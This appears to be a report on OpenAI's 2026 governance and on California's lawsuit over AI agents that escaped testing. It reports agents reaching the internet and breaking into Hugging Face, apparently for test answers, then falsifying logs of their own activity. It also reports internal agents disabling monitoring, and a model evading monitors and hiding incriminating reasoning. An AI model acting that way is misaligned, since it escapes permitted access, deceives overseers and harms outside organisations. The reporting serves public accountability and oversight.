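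In July OpenAI had added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, a year after the agreements, counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Before Christiano joined, nine of the ten Foundation directors sat on both. The critics had written to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, in May that this structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight".

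Critics call Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suspect it was a public relations move, since it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety. They are right that OpenAI appointed only the minimum number of directors, but Christiano was a better choice than the conditions required. In November 2025, Not for Private Gain had hoped for a new director with expertise in safety and security, which clause 14 does not require. OpenAI also let Christiano observe OpenAI Group's board, a right that the memorandum guarantees only to the committee's chair.

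Christiano's vote on the safety committee may matter more than his seat on the board. Kolter previously needed two of the three committee members who sat on both boards to win a majority. If those three are still on the committee, he and Christiano together need only one of them.

### The safety committee and the pauses of 2026

Kolter's testimony that the committee formally requested two delays is the best public evidence that it has used its power. The requests show that the committee was willing to object, but their number alone does not show how long OpenAI waited or whether the committee made them before or after the agreements.

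No public account credits the committee with any of the decisions that slowed OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it would slow development of Astra, an unreleased model | Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned run | Its research systems needed better security and monitoring |
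| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra | It considered the new safeguards sufficient |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | Announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its own Preparedness Framework required it to do so until it had the right safeguards. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety, according to Fortune (2026).

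OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained the pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company had restarted the largest run on 28 August. Neither post mentioned the committee.

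In September the explanations again came from staff and managers. OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the delay, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers the pause in training that began on 20 September. Earlier that month Sam Altman, the chief executive, had discussed with staff a voluntary pause that OpenAI might coordinate with rival companies (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

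Management therefore appears to have ordered both pauses. That is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI's leadership decides on safeguards and the committee oversees those decisions. The committee may still have reviewed the pauses in private, set terms for resuming, or made it clear beforehand that it would block a release, which would have given management a good reason to hold the model back itself.

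The release of GPT-6 Astra is more puzzling. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. If the committee's right of approval covers releases, the committee must have approved this one. Yet none of the seven main points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, is about the committee's review.

The committee would have had mixed evidence to discuss. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra was also less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When researchers told it to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade those monitors.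 A careful committee could have approved the release because Astra behaved better, or demanded better monitoring first because Astra was harder to monitor.

The public record contains no case from 2026 in which the committee stopped a model release that managers wanted. The absence of such a case doesn't show that the committee was passive, because its proceedings are confidential and it may rarely need to overrule managers if they are cautious. But only such a case would properly test the independence that Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, tried to secure. OpenAI could publish the dates and outcomes of the committee's objections without revealing technical secrets.

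### The mission and the tax form

OpenAI dropped wording about safety from its annual tax form, where a charity tells the Internal Revenue Service what it does. Critics accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, but rewording the form does not amend the certificate of incorporation, which contains a charity's legal purpose.

The new wording on the tax form did not break the agreement, because clause 3 of the memorandum ties the mission to the certificate. In March, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", the wording OpenAI has used for years (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*).

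Clause 3 leaves a small gap in its protection of the Foundation's mission. It preserves that mission only "as of the Recapitalization", and the 21-day notice in clause 19 applies to changes in OpenAI Group's mission, not the Foundation's. But clause 3 also requires the two missions to be identical, so if the Foundation changed its mission, OpenAI Group would have to make the same change, and California would then be entitled to notice.

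An attorney general who had to prove that directors neglected safety could still cite the tax form, where OpenAI stopped mentioning safety. That would be weak evidence on its own, because a company can change a form without changing how it tests models.

### Testing the critics' report card

The most specific legal claim in the critics' *OpenAI Report Card* is that the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the Foundation to "properly staff and resource" the safety committee, but no clause in the memorandum does so. The closest is clause 13, which covers the Foundation's access to staff and resources but does not guarantee the committee anything.

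The critics link their concern about staffing to Not for Private Gain's November 2025 statement, which listed full-time staff and outside experts as a sign of good faith to watch for, not as a duty. Bonta could argue that directors who leave the committee without help are breaching their general duty of care, but that argument would rest on charity law and be harder to win than a claim under a clear contract term.

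The critics also write that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since it dropped safety from its mission during the restructuring. Two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, well before the agreements. The other two were Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The critics say OpenAI dissolved Preparedness just before its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The memorandum does not protect any team, so these closures do not breach it. Closing a team could still make the committee's work harder, because part-time directors depend on employees to find and report problems.

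The critics also write that both the law and the agreement require OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. This is true of the Foundation's directors, but OpenAI Group's directors have this duty only on safety and security issues.

The strongest part of the *OpenAI Report Card* concerns conflicts of interest. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, an AI chipmaker. The critics report that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. In all, his stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion.

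The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing. The stakes alone do not prove self-dealing, because a company can manage a conflict by disclosing it and keeping the person who has it out of the decision. Clause 16 requires "robust" conflict of interest policies but does not ban such investments. To show a breach, Bonta would need to know who took part in the negotiations and whether the terms were fair.

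D'Angelo's stake in Cerebras bears most directly on safety because he joined the safety committee in 2024. A chip supplier earns more when OpenAI trains and runs more models, so his stake gives him a financial reason to dislike delays. Clause 8 forbids him from considering that interest, but the memorandum does not require him to sell his shares or leave the committee.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the *OpenAI Report Card* publicly. It has described the year more favorably in other statements. When the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it wrote that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and it credited the California and Delaware reviews with helping strengthen the framework. On safety, the company points to its pauses and the protections it added before releasing Astra. The critics reply that its reforms remain voluntary.

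### What the Musk trial revealed

Many details about conflicts became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. According to PBS, he wanted Altman off OpenAI's board, and a win could have disrupted the company's plans to sell shares to the public.

"This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. But safety still came up as evidence of how well the nonprofit's board controlled its chief executive.

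Musk's side claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer, Musk's expert witness on nonprofits, testified that a board cannot accept such conduct, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He assumed the claim was true, which Musk's lawyers still had to prove. Schizer also said that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reports. Since their failed attempt in 2023, the Foundation's directors have not had a good opportunity to show that they could dismiss a chief executive.

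Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He also said Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and pass that control to his children. He recalled that the founders did not want any single person to control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). That principle now counts against concentrating power in Altman too, and it is one reason an independent safety committee matters.

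Altman admitted under cross-examination that he had held an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a startup investor, although he told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity. Tech Brew reports that his lawyers complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not address whether OpenAI was keeping its promises to California and Delaware. But it removed the main private threat to the new structure, at least until the appeal, so supervision by the two attorneys general became more important.

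### The letter to the securities regulator

In May 2026, during the trial, ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share sales, to examine Altman's business dealings. Bonta and Jennings, both Democrats, were not among them. The House Oversight Committee had opened its own investigation.

The letter had no legal force, but its timing gave it some weight. In June OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering, and within days 42 attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Before a company can sell shares to the public, the SEC reviews its disclosures and can ask for corrections. Those disclosures must generally include deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director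 or executive has a material interest.

The ten attorneys general turned to a federal agency for information that the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish. The offering could also reveal more about the safety committee. Companies going public usually have to file their most important contracts, and these might include the unpublished one that defines the committee's right of approval. Because securities law exists to protect investors, the SEC can require OpenAI to describe the committee accurately, but it can't make the company strengthen a weak one.

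### Enforcement by California and Delaware

Bonta and Jennings have not publicly accused OpenAI of breaking any of their conditions. They may have raised problems privately, since the memorandum provides for regular meetings. When asked about OpenAI and its rival Anthropic on 30 September 2026, Bonta said his office was looking "very closely" at both and called the matter "a top priority" (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*).

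By then Bonta had also received a complaint under a different law, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which he enforces. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Even if the group is right, OpenAI may not have broken the memorandum, which requires annual reports on the mission but no risk assessment for each model.

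In November, Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group in the San Francisco court that the memorandum names for disputes. But he sued under unfair competition and public nuisance law, not for breach of the memorandum, as the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* shows.

He had practical reasons to do so. Unfair competition law allows civil penalties, which the memorandum doesn't provide. The lawsuit also concerns models that escaped during testing, and the memorandum covers who oversees safety in far more detail than how OpenAI must contain a model.

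The lawsuit also casts doubt on one of the agreement's main benefits, Bonta's regular access to information. He had to subpoena OpenAI about its escaped models, and he alleges that it still withheld details. If he is right, a year of scheduled meetings did not give him the information he needed when the models escaped.

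## California's lawsuit over AI agents that escaped OpenAI's control

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped from its tests and attacked other organizations' computers. The eight states that sued in October had raised the hacking alongside many complaints about ChatGPT. Bonta's case is about OpenAI losing control of its agents, and he can win it without showing that a chatbot hurt anyone.

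### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents running on those models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. According to Bonta's figures, reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days.

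The known damage was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, data or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers'.

The lapse in oversight was more serious. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The company says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

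OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what had happened. They reported that the agents had falsified some records of their own activity. But OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period ending on 13 July, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded, both of which a court would need to know about.

### From investigation to lawsuit

Other states acted before California. In their letter of 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general also warned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to preserve documents, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Alabama served its subpoena later that month. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over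 the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Bonta served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI had just apologized to Australia, where its agents had broken into a Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The agents had not accessed anyone's medical records, but the delay gave Bonta a reason to ask what else OpenAI had not disclosed.

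Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena, whereas the states that sued Meta in 2023 had investigated it for almost two years. He therefore went to court without most of the documents he wanted, but the lawsuit gives him another way to get them, because a judge can penalize a company that withholds evidence. His was the first state lawsuit devoted to the incident. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that it appeared to be the first state lawsuit over the incident.

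### What Bonta has to prove

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under two long-standing California laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and he needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it violates another law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and Bonta does not have to show that anyone relied on the deception. Courts use several tests for unfairness, one of which weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness.

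MLex (2026) reported in August that some observers doubted consumer protection law was suited to internal tests of products a company was not selling. But California's statute covers business practices in general, and OpenAI runs these tests to develop models it intends to sell or use.

Bonta's public nuisance claim requires an unreasonable interference with a shared right. In support, he argues that rogue agents could disrupt power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). None of the known attacks did harm on that scale, so he would need to show that the threat is real and continuing.

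OpenAI can reply that it has already reduced the danger. Xinhua reports that the company promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. Bonta points to two later disclosures by OpenAI. In October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If monitoring is becoming less reliable, OpenAI's promise to do more of it is weak evidence that the danger has passed.

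### Penalties and court orders

Bonta wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay up to $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The penalty applies to each defendant separately. Three ways of counting the violations give very different totals.

| What the court might count as one violation | Number | Maximum if both defendants are liable for all |
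|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| An action by an agent in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A Californian who saw a misleading assurance | 1 million, for illustration | $5 billion |

Bonta's best chance of a large penalty is therefore to prove deception, even though the escapes were more dangerous than the statements. But the order he wants would probably matter more than the money. He has asked the judge, in general terms, to make OpenAI stop the unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. The judge could turn this into specific duties, such as having outside specialists inspect a test environment before a dangerous experiment and reporting any escape to the state within a day.

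A court could supervise such duties more easily than the eight states' proposed limits on self-improving models, because an inspector can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet.

Bonta still has to persuade a judge. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) compares the lawsuit with the state's treatment of Waymo. That same month, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, effective immediately. The department could do this because driverless cars need its permission to operate, but no California agency issues permits for AI experiments.

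### The allegations against OpenAI

In his complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. For weeks before the July attack, he says, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources. Headwaters Wire reports that he also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

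Bonta also objects that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during training and experiments. Doing so can be legitimate, since testers can't measure a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But without those safeguards, the company depends almost entirely on the test environment to contain the model.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". He has a legal reason to, because a company looks less blameworthy if no one could have expected what its machine did. Elsewhere in the complaint he writes that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". Both claims can be true, because OpenAI could have known that it needed strong containment without knowing what its agents would do if they got out.

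Lawyers quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect a central question in negligence suits over such agents to be whether the harm was foreseeable, and they expect this to become easier to prove as incidents multiply. Bonta has not sued for negligence, but earlier escapes would still help him show that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous when it described them as safe.

OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua. In one of the known cases, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's critical systems.

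The total of 80 is a poor measure of how dangerous the incidents were, since one might be a break-in and another a brief connection to a forbidden website. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that most were of low severity and had little or no impact. The fact that OpenAI's public list included only 27 of them would help prove deception if the company had presented the list as complete. Otherwise, OpenAI could argue that it had disclosed the cases that mattered, and the judge would need descriptions of the other 53 to decide.

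Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide those details. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that the company repeatedly obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive.

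This dispute should be the easiest to settle, because a judge can compare what Bonta requested with what OpenAI handed over. Companies often negotiate the scope of a subpoena and deliver documents in stages, so a limited response after 47 days does not prove obstruction. Withholding a list of incidents the company had already counted is harder to excuse.

### OpenAI's reply

Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google have said their models carried out similar attacks. Pusateri added that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

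The comparison with other companies is accurate, but it may hurt OpenAI as much as it helps. If every laboratory has this problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. Its rivals' failures also do not make its own statements about testing true.

Bonta's office says it is also monitoring the rest of the industry, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same San Francisco court (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, who co-led the December 2025 letter on delusional chatbot answers when he was New Jersey's attorney general, and Tyler Whitmer, who had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

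The nonprofits are suing under the same statute as Bonta, but private plaintiffs, unlike an attorney general, must show that a violation cost them money or property. Bonta's narrower case is therefore more likely to reach a decision on whether OpenAI broke the law.

The defenses OpenAI has used in lawsuits over ChatGPT also fit this case poorly. It cannot blame a user, such as a gunman or a troubled teenager, because its own agents attacked Hugging Face during its own experiment. Breaking into a computer is not protected speech, and Section 230 covers information that other people provide, not intrusions by a company's software. OpenAI's better arguments are that the harm was limited, that its public statements were accurate when read in full, and that it has fixed the problem. No ruling on these arguments had been reported by early December.

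### Why California's AI safety law did not cover the attack

California already had a law that addresses loss of control, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Its main duties apply to AI developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their published frameworks cover risks including serious cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own and models that evade human control. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, every three months they must also send the state an assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, and they may not lie about catastrophic risks.

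A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the attorney general to sue for penalties. It lists four kinds of violation, and Bonta would face an obstacle with each.

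| Violation | How it might apply to OpenAI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | OpenAI described its tests as closely controlled | SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith |
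| Failing to follow its own framework | OpenAI allegedly lacked the monitoring it had promised | The promise may not be part of the framework that SB 53 enforces |
| Failing to publish or send a required document | OpenAI owes the state assessments of internal risks | Bonta would need to show that an assessment was missing or inadequate |

OpenAI did not have to report the attack because the law covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured (first row). Hugging Face suffered a break-in, but no one was hurt. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The same condition applies to theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

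An analysis by the California State Assembly lists a fourth category, which fits the case better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Bonta could argue that the agents met this definition because they falsified records. The category excludes tests designed to elicit such deception, but that exclusion might not apply because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Snow's statement would still help OpenAI, because it is hard to fault a company for not reporting something that the responsible state agency thought it didn't have to report.

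A report might not have informed the public either. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office is to publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

### Why Bonta used older laws

On the first page of his complaint, Bonta cites the Unfair Competition Law and California's nuisance statute but not SB 53. The size of the penalty probably doesn't explain the omission, since SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, 400 times as much as the Unfair Competition Law. If OpenAI had been required to report the 53 incidents missing from its public list, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would have been $53 million.

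A better explanation is that the older laws let Bonta ask for an order to change how a company tests its models, without having to prove that anyone was injured. SB 53's enforcement section provides for a penalty but not for such an order. Using the older laws also avoids a dispute with another part of the state government over what counted as a critical incident.

SB 53 could still become part of the case. Violating another law is an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so Bonta could use a breach of SB 53 to support his existing claim, or ask to add a separate one. He had another opportunity to enforce the act in February, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI denied the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). No lawsuit under SB 53 had been reported by early December.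 At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right. An annual audit might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but it could have missed it if engineers built or changed the environment after the audit.

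OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could burden smaller competitors but might also be necessary. In Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI could cite the request as evidence that SB 53 did not yet require such monitoring, while Bonta could use it to argue that the company knows monitoring is essential.

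New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, gives the state's attorney general a similar power with larger fines. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). The maximum for 53 violations would be $157 million, about three times California's. The act also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. It is due to take effect in January 2027, too late for the July attack. The higher fines and shorter deadline help only if an escape counts as a reportable incident.

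### Whether the 2025 memorandum helped

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California does not block the lawsuit, because it preserves each side's rights in other cases. The agreement may also help Bonta justify suing the Foundation, since it confirms the authority of the Foundation's safety committee. Bonta can ask why the committee did not stop the tests or, if it did not know about the escapes, why no one told it.

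The memorandum does not seem to have given Bonta a head start. Alabama, which had no such agreement, subpoenaed OpenAI 40 days before California did. His remark about being engaged from the start suggests he may have been getting answers informally during those weeks.

If OpenAI did withhold details of the incidents, it might also have breached its promise in the memorandum to give Bonta's office timely information. He had a practical reason not to rely on this clause, because the two sides could have argued at length about how much detail it entitles him to, whereas his power to subpoena a company is well established.

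The agreement is somewhat awkward for Bonta. OpenAI can point out that he reviewed its governance for a year and a half and then accepted it. He can answer that he accepted promises about who would oversee safety and is now suing over how OpenAI ran its tests. The harder problem is that he must protect the Foundation's charitable assets while asking a court to take money from it. Even if OpenAI Group paid the whole penalty, the Foundation would bear part of the cost through its shares in the company. An order to make the tests safer would cost the charity less than a multibillion-dollar penalty and would also serve its mission.

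## The dispute over federal preemption of state AI law

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried twice to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, the second time with President Trump's open support. Dozens of attorneys general opposed each attempt, including at least 11 Republicans the second time, and both attempts failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, but a year later it had produced little in court. By then federal regulators were investigating some of the same companies as the states.

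### What preemption would displace

Congress can preempt state law by passing a law that conflicts with it or by forbidding states to regulate a subject. A president cannot do either alone, because an executive order only directs federal agencies. State AI laws therefore remain in effect until a court strikes them down or Congress displaces them, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains.

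The effect of a congressional ban on the attorneys general's power would depend on its wording. A ban on state laws about AI would cover California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which single out AI developers. It would probably not cover a statute against deceptive business practices, which applies to businesses generally. Charity supervision is even further from AI regulation because it applies to nonprofits of every kind.

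Rob Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit over OpenAI's escaped agents could therefore survive such a ban, because he sued under California's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The ban would, however, block a suit for penalties under SB 53.

But general laws can produce orders that are specifically about AI. If an Arkansas judge used consumer protection law to forbid OpenAI to develop self-improving models, the company could argue that the state was in effect regulating AI. If Congress had also set national safety rules that allowed the work, OpenAI would have a stronger argument that the order conflicted with federal law. Penalties for false advertising would be much safer from preemption, because Congress is unlikely to let AI companies deceive their customers.

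### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to their budget bill. It would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decision-making tools. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan coalition of state AGs oppose federal effort*, the draft did not appear intended to affect neutral laws that treat AI and other systems the same way. The attorneys general would therefore have kept most of the powers they used against chatbot companies later that year.

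Forty attorneys general opposed the moratorium anyway. In a joint letter to Congress, they called it "irresponsible" to block all state action while Congress failed to act, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. Bonta, who signed the letter, said states had to be able to respond to "emerging and evolving AI technology". Under the moratorium, a state that found a gap in its general laws could not have enforced a new AI law to fill it until 2035.

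On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) notes that state lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties had rallied against it. Their influence was smaller than the margin suggests, because Republican governors had also objected and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had just abandoned a five-year compromise she had negotiated. That left other senators little reason to defend the moratorium.

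That compromise might have hurt the attorneys general more than the original would have. It spared general laws on deceptive practices and children's online safety only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies could have cited that phrase in almost any consumer protection case.

### The second attempt and the second letter

In November 2025, supporters of a ban on state AI regulation tried to add it to the annual defense bill. The attorneys general of New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah, two Republicans and two Democrats, led a second letter to Congress on 25 November. They warned about scams, chatbots that behave inappropriately with children, and "delusional generative AI outputs", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Two weeks later, 42 attorneys general wrote to the chatbot companies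 about such outputs.

Thirty-six attorneys general signed the letter to Congress, though some reports give other numbers. The count of 36 comes from the National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the letter and lists every signatory in *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*. The signatories represent 32 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands. Riley (2025), in *AGs Urge Congress To Reject Trump's Ban On State AI Laws*, gives 32 because she counts only states. MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025) attributes a count of 37 to Connecticut's announcement. Connecticut may have included Colorado, whose attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed the ban in a separate letter.

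Congress left the ban out of the final defense act, the National Law Review reports.

### Which Republicans signed

All the states missing from the November letter except Colorado had Republican attorneys general.

| | Republican attorneys general of the states |
|---|---|
| Signed (11) | Raúl Labrador (Idaho), Todd Rokita (Indiana), Kris Kobach (Kansas), Liz Murrill (Louisiana), Lynn Fitch (Mississippi), John Formella (New Hampshire), Dave Yost (Ohio), Dave Sunday (Pennsylvania), Alan Wilson (South Carolina), Jonathan Skrmetti (Tennessee), Derek Brown (Utah) |
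| Did not sign (17) | Steve Marshall (Alabama), Stephen Cox (Alaska), Tim Griffin (Arkansas), James Uthmeier (Florida), Chris Carr (Georgia), Brenna Bird (Iowa), Russell Coleman (Kentucky), Catherine Hanaway (Missouri), Austin Knudsen (Montana), Mike Hilgers (Nebraska), Drew Wrigley (North Dakota), Gentner Drummond (Oklahoma), Marty Jackley (South Dakota), Ken Paxton (Texas), Jason Miyares (Virginia), JB McCuskey (West Virginia), Keith Kautz (Wyoming) |

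By signing this letter, the 11 Republicans publicly opposed something the president had asked Congress to do, which the letters to chatbot companies had not required. Their signatures are therefore fairly good evidence of independence.

The 17 who did not sign did not necessarily favor a ban, and several took tougher action against AI companies than most of the signers. Uthmeier sued OpenAI, Marshall subpoenaed it, and Coleman sued Character.AI. Of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026, only Arizona, Idaho and Kansas had signed the letter to Congress. The attorneys general of Alabama, Alaska, Florida, Iowa and Kentucky did not sign that letter but did sign the December letter to chatbot companies, according to the list in Inside Investigator.

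Consumer protection law probably made it easier for a Republican attorney general to sue OpenAI, because the suit would not require defending the AI laws of California or Colorado, which Trump's administration disliked. A suit by a Republican state is therefore not by itself evidence that its attorney general disagreed with Trump about preemption.

### The executive order of December 2025

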